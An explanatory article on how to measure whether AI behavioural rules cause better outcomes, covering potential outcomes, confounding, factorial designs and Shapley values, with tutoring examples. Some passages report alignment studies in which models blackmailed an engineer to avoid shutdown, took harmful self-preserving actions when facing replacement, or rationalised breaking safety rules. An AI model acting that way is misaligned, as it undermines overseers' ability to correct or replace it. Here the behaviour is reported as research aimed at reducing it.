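# How to tell whether an AI system's behavioural rules cause better or worse outcomes

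## What does it mean for a rule to cause an outcome?

Companies that build or deploy AI systems give them behavioural rules, which are instructions about how the system should act. A tutoring assistant may have the rule "give hints, not answers", and a chatbot may be instructed to admit when it is unsure or to suggest a break after a long session. Each rule is meant to serve a value, such as learning, honesty, wellbeing or privacy. Whether it does so is a causal question. A hints rule might help pupils learn more, do nothing, or drive frustrated pupils away. An evaluator has to find out which of these happened and whether it would have happened without the rule.

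A rule can reach a model through its system prompt, which is text that a developer or deployer places before the conversation, or through training, which instils the behaviour without such text. ChatGPT's study mode began with a prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a setting that guides students with questions and hints, using system instructions that the company wrote with teachers and scientists. In the blog post *OpenAI*, Willison (2025) got the model to print these instructions, which include the line "Guide users, don't just give answers." OpenAI chose a prompt because it could revise one quickly, and accepted some inconsistent behaviour as a result. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

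Prompts can change quickly. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) documents updates to the system prompt of xAI's "Ask Grok" function within a single week, and warns that users may attribute a prompt's effects to the model itself. An evaluator can make the opposite mistake and credit a rule with an improvement that came from a new version of the model.

Writing a rule down does not guarantee the behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's public document on how its models should behave. The document contains hard rules that no user or developer can override, and defaults that they can. OpenAI trains its models to follow this document and tests them against it, but says they do not yet fully match it. Training can lag behind the text, accidentally teach the wrong thing, or miss some situations entirely, and a model may apply what it learned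 to new situations in unintended ways.

For a rule to serve its value, it has to change what the model does, and that behaviour then has to change something in people or the world, which the evaluator measures as an outcome. Either step can fail. A model told to give pupils hints may hand over the answer anyway, or it may give only hints while the pupils paste their homework into a different chatbot. Reading transcripts tests only the first step. OpenAI's announcement of study mode quotes a student who finally understood a difficult topic after a three-hour session with it. Study mode may have made the difference, but three hours with ordinary ChatGPT or a textbook might have helped as much.

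### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Statisticians make the question precise with potential outcomes, an idea that Jerzy Neyman introduced for randomised experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin later extended to other kinds of data. For one pupil and one test, Y(1) is the score the pupil would get if the tutor ran with the rule, and Y(0) is the score the same pupil would get over the same period without it. The effect of the rule on that pupil is Y(1) − Y(0). If the pupil would score 62 with the rule and 55 without it, the effect is 7 points.

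Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, stressed that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. "The effect of the hints rule" is therefore incomplete without a comparator, the condition that defines Y(0). The comparator could be the same tutor with no rule, an older rule or an opposite rule, or it could be no AI at all, and the effect may differ each time.

Holland also named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, which is that nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same unit. His example is a fourth-grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. At the end of the year, the child has one test score. The score the child would have got on the other programme is the counterfactual, and no measurement can recover it.

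The two ways around the problem both rest on assumptions. The first is to assume that the unit stays the same between trials. For example, flicking a light switch on and off shows what the switch does if nothing else in the room changes in between. This assumption works well enough for laboratory equipment and, up to a point, for the AI model itself, which an engineer can run again on the same stored conversation with the rule removed. It fails for pupils, because a child who has learned fractions with hints cannot unlearn them and start again by being given the answers.

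The other way is to give up on the single pupil and ask about the average. Writing E for the average over a population, the average effect is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

The right-hand side contains two separate averages, so we can estimate E[Y(1)] from pupils who have the rule and E[Y(0)] from pupils who do not. These averages don't show how much the effect varies between pupils. A rule that adds 10 points for three quarters of pupils and takes 10 from the rest has an average effect of 5, the same as a rule that adds 5 for everyone.

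*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) applies the same notation to choices that language model developers make. Y(a) is the outcome under system choice a, which may be a prompt template, and E[Y(a) − Y(a′)] is the average effect of choosing a over a′. This notation can be used to compare five wordings of a rule as easily as to compare having the rule with not having it.

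### Counterfactual impact evaluation

Governments faced this problem long before AI developers did. Like a behavioural rule, a training scheme for unemployed people is introduced to do good, and if things change afterwards, officials want to know whether the scheme caused the change. One way to find out is to compare the results with an estimate of what would have happened without the scheme. In the European Union, this is called counterfactual impact evaluation.

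*What are counterfactual impact evaluations teaching us about enterprise and innovation support?* (Mouqué, 2012) recounts how the European Commission's department for regional policy has promoted the approach since 2008, borrowing control groups from medicine and the social sciences. Mouqué says such techniques were unknown in regional policy before then. Officials had often counted the jobs that subsidised firms reported, even though many of the firms would have hired those people anyway. For one Italian investment scheme, the official count was 82,000 jobs created, but a comparison with a control group put the figure at 12,000. Across three schemes, in Germany, Italy and Poland, the official counts were too high by a median factor of four.

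The European Commission's employment department followed with *Design and commissioning of counterfactual impact evaluations* (2013), a handbook for the officials who run the European Social Fund, which pays for training and job schemes. It explains the idea by comparing an unemployed trainee's job status after a course with what it would have been without the course, all else equal. In 2013 the department also set up a Centre for Research on Impact Evaluation at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, and funded eight pilot studies. *Synthesis report on the Pilot projects* (Elia, Santangelo and Schnepf, 2015) describes differences in results that nobody could have predicted from the schemes' aims. Training raised employment among young jobless Italians by 4 to 11 percentage points in three areas, while courses open to the whole workforce in Estonia and Lithuania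 generally had no significant effect, or even prolonged unemployment.

Such studies are still being done. Daminger, Huber and Nowotny (2026) carried one out for the Commission, *Counterfactual Impact Evaluation of Cohesion Policy 2014-2020*. Meroni (2025), in *Counterfactual Impact Evaluation in Action*, gives the central question as "Did the intervention make a difference?" But Heinemann, Asatryan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Objectivity and Decision Relevance*, found that evaluations of EU regional programmes still rarely use counterfactual methods. They also cite an analysis of more than 2,500 national evaluations, none of which reached a very negative conclusion. The authorities that run the programmes usually commission the evaluations too, and an AI developer that assesses its own rules is in much the same position.

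*A note on the impact evaluation of public policies* (Loi and Rodrigues, 2012) explains why two shortcuts that tempt evaluators in either field usually fail. The first compares the same people before and after a scheme begins, but other things also change in that time, as when pupils get older or the developer updates the model. The second compares people who have the scheme with people who do not, but these groups tend to differ even before it begins.

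### A tutor in two kinds of school

A made-up case shows how badly the with-and-without comparison can go wrong. An AI tutor runs in weak schools and strong schools, with 1,000 pupils in each. The rule "hints, not answers" is on for 800 of the weak-school pupils, perhaps because their teachers worried more about copying, and for only 200 of the strong-school pupils. At the end of term everyone sits a test without AI help. (The scores are invented, though Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, cite evidence that tutoring safeguards may soften the harm AI help can do to later unaided work.)

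| | Rule on: mean score (pupils) | Rule off: mean score (pupils) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak schools | 50 (800) | 45 (200) | +5 |
| Strong schools | 80 (200) | 75 (800) | +5 |
| All pupils together | 56 (1,000) | 69 (1,000) | −13 |

The arithmetic in the bottom row is correct. With the rule on, the mean is (800 × 50 + 200 × 80) / 1,000 = 56. With it off, the mean is (200 × 45 + 800 × 75) / 1,000 = 69. Someone who saw only these two means would conclude that the rule lowers scores by 13 points and would switch it off, although pupils with the rule score 5 points higher in both kinds of school.

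School strength is a confounder here because it influences both whether the rule applies and the outcome. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, describe a doctor who prefers one of two treatments for sicker patients, which makes that treatment look worse than it is. Frauen and colleagues describe the same problem in software that sends harder questions to a larger model, which then appears to perform badly.

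If the 5 points are a true effect, the distortion is 18 points. Without the rule, the pupils who had it would have averaged 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 75 = 51, which is 18 points below the 69 averaged by the pupils who did not have it. The rule raised the first group's average by 5 points, so the difference between the groups is 5 − 18 = −13.

That calculation assumed that, within each kind of tutor-using school, the pupils with the rule on and those with it off would have had the same average scores under the same setting. Identifying an effect means showing that it could be computed from unlimited data of the given kind under stated assumptions such as this one. Under this assumption, the 45 in the table can stand in for the average score that the other 800 weak-school pupils would have had without the rule. Half of all pupils attend each kind of school, so E[Y(1)] = 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 80 = 65, E[Y(0)]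 = 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 75 = 60, and the average effect is 5. The table can't confirm the assumption. If teachers in the weak schools turned the rule on for their keenest pupils, some of the 5 points are due to the pupils' keenness rather than the rule.

Estimation means getting a usable number from limited data. If scores within each cell of the table have a standard deviation of 15 and pupils' results are independent of one another, the estimate of 5 has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 1.6 points either way, and the raw gap of −13 has a margin of about 1.7. With a hundred times as many pupils, the raw gap's margin would shrink to 0.17, but the answer would still be 18 points off. Frauen and colleagues make the same point about a language model that scores replies and favours long ones. Scoring more replies makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

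In the table, "rule on" means that the setting was on, whether or not the tutor followed the rule. In a randomised study, a comparison on that basis gives the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being assigned the rule. Comparing conversations in which the tutor gave only hints with those in which it revealed an answer could mislead, because pupils who pester the tutor are probably the ones who get answers, and they may differ from the rest in ways that affect their scores. Dawid and Musio describe the parallel in drug trials, where the drug is assigned at random but patients decide whether to take it. The intention-to-treat effect avoids this problem because it compares the groups as they were randomised. It is also often more useful to a deployer, who can switch a rule on but cannot guarantee that the model will comply.

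### The cause of one person's harm

So far, this section has discussed what a rule does across a population. A parent whose child gave up on a course may instead ask whether the rule caused that child to give up. Dawid and Musio call the population question one of "effects of causes" and the parent's question one of "causes of effects". They illustrate the difference with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that the drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show both that the drug can cause diabetes and that it had done so in the individual case. The court accepted that the first point could be considered for the highest dose, but found the second unproven for the two women whose cases it examined closely.

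Suppose a randomised trial finds that 30 of every 100 pupils drop the course with the hints rule on and 12 of every 100 with it off. The risk ratio, RR, is 30/12 = 2.5. A particular pupil had the rule and dropped out. The probability that this pupil would have stayed without the rule is at least

(RR − 1)/RR = 1.5/2.5 = 0.6.

Of the 30 pupils who drop out under the rule, at most 12 would have dropped out anyway, so the rule caused at least 18 of the dropouts, or 60 per cent. It could have caused all 30 if the 12 who quit without the rule were all different pupils, who were bored by ready-made answers and would have stayed if given hints. We can't tell from the trial where between 18 and 30 the true number lies, because that would require seeing the same pupils under both conditions. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) gives the same range, 0.60 to 1, using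 the same two figures for deaths among exposed and unexposed people.

The bound depends on two conditions. The pupil must resemble the pupils in the trial closely enough for their risks to apply, which Dawid and Musio call exchangeability. Knowing that this pupil had the rule must also give no information about how the pupil would respond with or without it, which they call ignorability. Ignorability is doubtful if pupils choose the setting themselves. Without ignorability, according to *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), neither experimental data nor ordinary records can narrow the range alone, but the two together can.

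We can replace the minimum of 60 per cent with an exact figure only if we also assume monotonicity, which here means that the rule never keeps a pupil who would otherwise have left. That is hard to believe of a hints rule. *Causes of Effects via a Bayesian Model Selection Procedure* (2018) raises a similar doubt about medicine, where an allergic patient may do worse on a treatment that helps others.

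A civil court that decides on the balance of probabilities needs a probability of causation above 50 per cent, and a risk ratio (RR) above 2 is enough to establish that. A lower ratio does not rule it out. If 18 in 100 dropped out with the rule and 12 in 100 without it, the RR would be 1.5 and the minimum probability one third, but the true probability could still be anything up to 1. Better information about the individual can raise the minimum. Suppose half the pupils in the original trial had low marks beforehand, and their dropout rates were 40 per cent with the rule and 10 per cent without it, while the other pupils' rates were 20 and 14 per cent. The overall rates are still 30 and 12 per cent, but the probability that the rule caused a pupil to drop out is now at least 75 per cent for one with low marks and at least 30 per cent for one of the others.

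## What exactly is compared when one rule changes?

"The hints rule" can mean the sentence in the system prompt, the training based on that sentence, or the tutor's behaviour of giving hints, however the developer produced it. Each has its own effect, so a result for one may not hold for the others.

The same text can have opposite effects in a model's prompt and in its training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained its Claude models not to take harmful actions such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. One text the researchers tried begins "You stop at nothing to achieve your goals". The model misbehaved more often with this text in its prompt. But training the model on well-behaved replies reduced misbehaviour more when the text was placed before those replies.

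Training examples that show the same behaviour can still have different effects. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant turned down an unethical shortcut. In fictional test scenarios, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then generated new replies with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be honest and open about uncertainty, and deleted those instructions before training. In the new replies, the assistant still turned down the shortcut but more often explained its ethical reasons. Training on the replies from the best set of instructions reduced the rate to about 3 per cent. Someone who defined the rule as "turn down the shortcut" would have counted both sets of examples as the same treatment.

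An evaluator can assign a rule's wording by editing the prompt, and can assign training by preparing two copies of a model that differ only in their training. The evaluator cannot assign the behaviour directly, because the model may not comply, so estimating the behaviour's separate effect requires stronger assumptions.

### Compared with what?

What a school can learn about the hints rule depends on what the rule is compared with. Comparing it with no rule shows whether to switch it on, and comparing it with last term's rule shows whether the new version is better. Comparing it with an opposite rule, "give the answer at once", shows how much the direction of the instruction matters. Comparing the tutor with no AI shows whether to offer it at all. A hints tutor could beat an answer-giving tutor and still leave pupils worse off than a textbook would. Similarly, if a trial compares a flattering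 chatbot with a critical one but includes no neutral version, researchers can't tell which of the two changed people.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) shows how much the answer can depend on this choice. Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, and the later training that turns it into an assistant. OpenAI made three versions of a model similar to its o4-mini. It midtrained one on 230,000 documents in which AI systems behave well and another on 230,000 in which they behave badly, and it skipped midtraining for the third. It then gave all three the same reasoning training.

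On a varied set of chat tests, the version given documents about good behaviour and the version given documents about bad behaviour each scored at least as well as the version given none. On one benchmark, the "bad" version outscored the "good" one. The good documents therefore seem to help compared with no documents, but make no consistent difference compared with the bad ones. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may simply make the topic more prominent to the model. A developer deciding whether to add the documents would care about the first comparison, while a researcher would need the second to find out whether the conduct described in them matters.

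The measured effect of a single sentence also depends on what it is compared with. In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) asked two open models to complete "3+2=". They placed one of seven short texts, or none, before the question, along with any selection of ten worked sums, which makes 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts. The score was the probability of the answer "5" divided by its probability when the model saw the question alone. For Mistral-7B, "To do addition, add the two numbers" raised the score by 0.176 on average compared with no text. The opposite instruction, "To do addition, subtract the two numbers", raised it by 0.134, so the correct instruction raised the score by only 0.042 more than its opposite.

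### What else the words change

Adding a rule to a prompt changes more than the behaviour the rule describes. The prompt gets longer, its tone may change, and the model may react in ways that nobody asked for. A tutor with the hints rule may also write shorter replies and ask more questions, so if its pupils do better, the cause may be the hints, the shorter replies or the extra questions. A tutoring prompt that also adds worked solutions for the model to consult changes even more at once.

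This matters to anyone who wants to conclude that hints help, or who plans to reword the rule or move it to another product. It doesn't matter much to a school deciding whether to use the whole text, because the school would get the combined effect of all its parts.

Adding even a meaningless character can change a model's score. One of the seven texts that Lauziere and colleagues tried was a lone underscore. It made no significant difference to Mistral-7B, but it lowered the average score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B by 0.231, more than the correct instruction about addition raised it. Comparing a rule with no text at all therefore measures the effect of adding any text as well as the effect of what the rule says.

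A useful control is a neutral text of equal length. For the hints rule, this could be a sentence about spelling and layout in the same tone. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to test a reminder meant to stop models from seeing correlations that are not there. The control is a reminder of similar length that contains little more than a request for a clear, properly formatted answer. Both texts changed the model's internal activity related to structure and instructions, but only the real reminder substantially increased activity linked to analysis and causal reasoning.

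It is hard to make a text neutral, though. *PsyAgent* (2026) concerns prompts that give a model a personality profile. Its control swaps in mismatched content of almost the same length, averaging 513.92 tokens against 514.27 (a token is a word or a piece of one), so length alone can't explain a difference in results. But the mismatched content may give the model contradictory cues, and the comparison would then partly measure the confusion they cause.

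Training experiments need this control too. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a model on harmful medical advice and another, with the same settings, on correct medical advice. The copy trained on correct advice did not differ significantly from the original. The copy trained on harmful advice scored 25.8 points lower than the other copy, a gap that further medical training alone can't explain. By contrast, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares documents with question-and-answer pairs as ways to teach a model concern for animals. The documents supplied 5.12 million relevant tokens and the pairs about 0.19 million, partly because developers normally train only on the answers. Any difference in results could therefore come from the format or from the documents supplying 27 times as much material.

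Matching prompt length differs from adjusting for reply length, because the evaluator chooses the prompt but the rule changes the reply's length. If hints help pupils partly because they are short, adjusting for reply length removes part of the rule's effect. In an experiment reported in *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), altering a model's internal activity changed how empathetic its replies seemed and also shortened them by about 34 words. The paper's analysis adjusts for length, with the caveat that this cannot rule out other effects of the alteration.

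### One rule out, or every combination

System prompts usually contain many rules, and a rule that is harmless alone may cause harm when combined with others. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a brevity instruction to Claude Code, its coding agent. According to InfoQ (2026), it included the line "keep final responses to 100 words or less", and weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Later tests, which removed parts of the system to see what changed, showed a 3 per cent drop for two models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20 and said it had hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes".

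A leave-one-out test removes one rule and keeps all the others. A factorial design tests combinations of rules. With two rules, A and B, there are four combinations: neither, A alone, B alone and both.

Suppose rule A is "give hints, not answers" and rule B is "keep replies under 100 words". A school randomly assigns pupils to the four versions of the tutor, and their average test scores (invented here) are as follows.

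| | Without B | With B | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without A | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| With A | 65 | 63 | −2 |
| Effect of A | +5 | +1 | |

Rule A adds 5 points alone but only 1 beside B, perhaps because very short hints are hard to follow. Its average effect is (5 + 1)/2 = 3. B adds 2 points alone and removes 2 beside A, so its average effect is (2 − 2)/2 = 0. The interaction is the change in A's effect when B is present, (63 − 62) − (65 − 60) = −4.

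"The effect of the hints rule" could therefore mean 5, 1 or 3. *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement*, a guideline for medical research, lists the same three comparisons and recommends that researchers state which one they mean. According to *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, many trials compare everyone who has A with everyone who does not because it is efficient, even though the researchers want to know what A does alone. *Estimands for factorial trials* (Kahan, Morris and colleagues, 2022) recommends deciding how to treat B before choosing the analysis. For an AI developer, that decision depends mostly on where the rule will run. If 90% of the tutors already have rule B, adding A to all of them would raise scores by an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 points, rather than 3.

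The average effect is popular because it uses all the data. With 500 pupils in each of the four groups and a standard deviation of 15, its 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.3 points. The margin is 1.9 for the effect of A alone, which uses only half the pupils, and 2.6 for the interaction. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the average effect would take four times as many pupils, which is one reason trials often miss interactions.

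In a leave-one-out test of the two-rule prompt, deleting A would lower the score from 63 to 62, and deleting B would raise it to 65. Someone who has that prompt and wants to remove one rule needs exactly this information. The test doesn't measure A's effect on an empty prompt, which is a gain of 5 points.

Kutasov and colleagues applied the leave-one-out approach to the steps they used to produce a set of training conversations. Misbehaviour after training was 2 per cent when they left out the step in which Claude rewrote the prompts, which is within the margin of error of the full process, and 19 per cent when they left out the step in which it rewrote the replies. They credit rewriting the replies with a 19-fold reduction. That figure was measured with the other steps in place, so it doesn't measure what rewriting the replies would achieve without them.

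Testing every combination of rules soon becomes impossible because each added rule doubles the number of prompts. Five rules require 32 prompts and ten require 1,024. A research project described by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, splits Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. Testing every combination of 205 rules would take about 5 × 10⁶¹ prompts, whereas a leave-one-out test would take 206. A fractional factorial design is a compromise that tests a chosen subset of combinations, but it cannot separate some effects from interactions between rules.

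### Sharing out the credit

Together, rules A and B raise the score from 60 to 63. Leave-one-out gives A a credit of 1 and B a credit of −2, which add up to −1 rather than 3. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives a starker example, in which two inputs score 0 separately and 1 together. Removing either one lowers the score to 0, so each gets a credit of 1, and the credits add up to 2 instead of 1.

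The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this. It adds the rules one at a time, notes how much each changes the score when it arrives, and averages over every possible order. If A comes first, it adds 5 and B then takes away 2. If B comes first, it adds 2 and A then adds 1. A's Shapley value is (5 + 1)/2 = 3 and B's is (−2 + 2)/2 = 0, which together make the 3 points. In general, for n rules that form the set N, where v(S) is the score with the rules in S, the Shapley value of rule i is

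φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other rules, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of rules in S.

Naudot and colleagues list three attractive properties of the method. The credits add up to the total, two rules that always contribute equally get equal credit, and a rule that never changes anything gets none. The first property can fail with language models because the same prompt may produce different replies each time. If an evaluator reruns a prompt each time the formula uses its score, the random differences do not cancel. Storing and reusing one score for each prompt makes the credits add up again, but does not make that score more accurate.

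A rule's Shapley value does not predict the result of deleting that rule. In the two-rule prompt, B has a value of 0, but deleting it raises the score by 2 points. Deleting A, which has a value of 3, lowers the score by only 1 point. The effect of deleting a rule depends on a single comparison, between the full prompt and the prompt without that rule. For a prompt with n rules, the Shapley value gives this comparison a weight of 1/n and gives the remaining weight to comparisons between smaller prompts, which the developer may have no plans to use.

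### Every combination of five components

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested every combination of five components that developers commonly add to AI agents. The components were instructions for planning, using search tools, keeping a working memory, structured reasoning and self-review after each step ("reflection"). Each was a block of roughly 260 to 450 characters in the system prompt. All 32 versions of the agent, based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one source. The study had no human users and measured task success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well an answer's words overlap with the correct ones.

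With nothing added the agent scored 0.047, and with all five components it scored 0.210. The last column below follows from Liu's scores.

| Component | Shapley value | Score after deletion from the full set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | 0.027 | −0.183 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | 0.142 | −0.068 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | 0.210 | 0.000 |
| Memory | −0.016 | 0.254 | +0.044 |
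| Planning | −0.029 | 0.213 | +0.003 |

A developer who followed the Shapley values would delete planning first and gain almost nothing. Deleting memory gained much more in this single run, but that gain was probably noise. When Liu repeated selected versions ten times, the full set averaged 0.177 and the version without memory averaged 0.170. The advantage of tool use alone is better supported, since it averaged 0.233 and beat the full set in eight of the ten runs.

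The tool-use component combines more than one change, because its block also contains the command for submitting an answer. The other versions lacked this command, which Liu notes partly explains why they scored so badly. The same problem affects a control in which Liu replaced components with meaningless padding of equal length. Two real components scored 0.198 and the padding scored 0.031, which Liu takes as evidence that prompt length does not explain the interference. But agents without tools averaged only 0.043, so the difference may largely reflect the lack of tools. Adding padding to the tools-only agent would have tested the effect of length more directly.

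The components also interacted. When Liu added structured reasoning to tool use alone, the score fell from 0.284 to 0.217, but when planning and reflection were also present, adding it raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. Liu found that a regression with one fixed effect per component and no interactions still explained 92 per cent of the variation among the 32 scores. But tool use alone accounts for about 86 per cent of it, so the good fit is little evidence of how the other four components affect one another.

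Lauziere and colleagues fitted the same kind of regression to their arithmetic prompts. It estimates

score = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + error,

where each x is 1 if a piece of text is present and 0 if it is not, and each β is the average effect of that piece. The regressions explained 72 per cent of the variation for Mistral-7B and 76 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. With the question alone every x is 0, so β₀ is the predicted score, and the true score is 1 by definition. The estimates of β₀ were 1.604 and 3.324. A regression can describe thousands of prompts fairly well on average and still be far out for the one that matters, in this case the prompt with no rules.

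Results may not carry over to another model either. "Pretend you're a math expert" had a coefficient of −3.057 for GPT-OSS-20B and +0.045 for Mistral-7B. In Liu's study, adding reflection to tool use lowered the score by 0.072 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and raised it by 0.072 on the 70-billion-parameter one, while eight versions of an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 all scored between 0.395 and 0.398. The task mattered too. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, the small Llama model did best with tools, reasoning and reflection together, answering 43 per cent correctly, compared with 24 per cent for the full set of components. Rewording the components changed the ranking of the combinations considerably, so a result for one wording of a rule may not hold for a paraphrase.

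### Same fine-tuning, different specification

The cleanest way to compare rules that developers train into a model is to change the specification, the document that sets out the rules, and keep the rest of the training the same. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with two copies of Llama 3.1-8B. Before fine-tuning, each copy was trained on synthetic documents about a different specification. Both specifications favoured the same cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one gave affordability as the reason and the other gave a preference for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned identically on conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in fields such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Since the fine-tuning was identical, the difference must come from the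 specifications.

A second experiment tested a specification about self-preservation on the Qwen models, using scenarios in which an AI email agent learns that its company may replace it. Having the models read about the specification and then fine-tuning them on good examples cut the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. Neither stage alone reduced the rate nearly as much, so testing them only separately would have understated the value of both. These rates describe what the models did in invented scenarios, so they are not evidence that outcomes improved for anyone.

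Li and colleagues also compared three specifications with the same five core rules. One stated only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one added detailed subrules until it was as long as the version with explanations. Models were trained on the same amount of data for each specification. One outcome was how often a model twisted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20 per cent of cases with the bare rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations. Compared with the bare rules, explanations appear to reduce the rate by 18 points. But subrules reduced it by 8 points without explaining anything, so explanations reduced it by only 10 points more than an equally long text did.

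Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, got a different result with GPT-OSS-20B. They too gave a model the same five rules but varied the reason given for them. The model was told either that its constitution assigned the rules, that they followed from a value, or nothing about why they applied. The researchers then rewarded the model for breaking the rules. The reason given made no meaningful difference to how the model rationalised its violations. This does not contradict Li and colleagues outright, because the later training worked against the rules, and the value was loyalty to America, an odd basis for a rule about honesty. The researchers also trained only one model per constitution, so they could have missed a modest difference.

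*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined how well such effects survive. The models chose crews for trading ships and could follow either a charter of rules or profit. Some were first trained on documents about the charter, while a control group was trained on the same amount of unrelated text. When the fine-tuning examples fitted both motives equally well, a model trained on the charter documents followed the charter in 90 per cent of the test cases where the two conflicted. When the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 per cent) to favour profit, the figure fell to 13 per cent. The documents had a weaker effect on compliance with rules that the fine-tuning left out, raising it from 19 to 53 per cent in one model and from 26 to 37 per cent in another. In ordinary conversation, the model that followed the charter and the one that had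 largely abandoned it endorsed it about equally often, so asking them about their rules would not have revealed the difference.

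## How can a value be measured as an outcome?

Learning and wellbeing are too broad to measure directly. Before an evaluator can compare pupils with and without the hints rule, someone has to decide what counts as learning and how to score it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, uses a process from measurement theory for this. Researchers start with a background concept, which covers everything people might mean by a word such as "learning". They narrow it to a precise definition, choose observable indicators, and turn those into scores.

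Learning could mean remembering facts, understanding why a method works or becoming able to study alone. A school might define it as solving unfamiliar fraction problems without help two weeks after the unit ends. The indicators would be pupils' answers to twenty new problems, and the outcome would be the average percentage correct. For a rule that an AI should suggest a break after a long chat, a developer might define wellbeing as not feeling lonely in an ordinary week. The indicators would be answers to a loneliness questionnaire, and the outcome would be the average score after four weeks. Each step leaves something out, so someone who sleeps badly because of late-night chats could still report little loneliness on the questionnaire.

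Social scientists call a quantity they can't measure directly, such as learning, a construct. A measure has construct validity if its scores reflect the construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces two classic tests to Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same construct agree, so pupils who do well on the fractions test should also do well when a teacher questions them. Discriminant validity means that the measure does not mainly track a different construct. For example, a fractions test full of long word problems may mostly measure reading.

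A measure can pass both tests in ordinary use but fail in an experiment, because the rule may change what the score means. For example, the number of messages pupils send may be a fair sign of their interest, but if a hints rule makes every problem take six messages instead of two, the number can rise even if their interest doesn't.

*Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed papers that used language models to measure things and found that most validation covered only convergent validity, which is whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same concept. Eight measurement tasks, across six papers, had no reported validation. The usual check is whether the model agrees with human annotators, but *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) points out that this agreement doesn't show that either the model or the annotators are measuring the intended concept.

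### What the model says, what users do, and what happens later

An evaluator can measure a rule's effects at three levels.

| Level | Hints rule, for learning | Break rule, for wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| What the model says | Share of replies that withhold the answer | Share of long chats in which it suggests a break |
| What the user does or feels soon after | Problems attempted, rating of the session | Whether the user stops, mood that evening |
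| What happens later | Unaided test two weeks on | Loneliness and sleep after a month |

The top row shows only whether the model complied. The other two rows show outcomes, but a rule can improve one and worsen the other. Hints make the work harder, so pupils may enjoy the session less but do better on the test. Pupils can also misjudge how much they have learned. In some experiments, a chatbot's sycophancy in conversation did not match its effect on people's choices.

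Garg, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers*, found a gap between the first two levels. They fine-tuned the open model Gemma 3-27B to support young people who care for a relative or friend. An LLM judge chose its replies over the original model's in 39 of the 46 pairs that counted. Then 90 young people chatted with one version or the other. Their average ratings were almost identical, at 7.38 out of 10 for the fine-tuned version and 7.44 for the original. But 22 of the 45 people who used the fine-tuned version found its replies too practical, compared with 6 of 45 for the original.

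The researchers changed the model rather than a rule, and they assigned people by time slot instead of at random. About seven in ten users of the original model reported caring duties, compared with about half of the users of the fine-tuned model, which may explain part of the difference. Both versions had a system prompt that asked for practical help and concise answers. Garg and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model may have followed this prompt more closely, in which case closer compliance gave its users something they did not want.

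User ratings can also diverge from later behaviour. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, built three versions of a WhatsApp exercise coach on the same model, one of them instructed not to be empathetic. Over six weeks, participants often rated that version as more engaging and useful, yet step counts rose more on average with the more empathetic versions. Only 13 people took part, so the step counts are weak evidence that empathy helps, but they are still a reason not to choose a coach on ratings alone.

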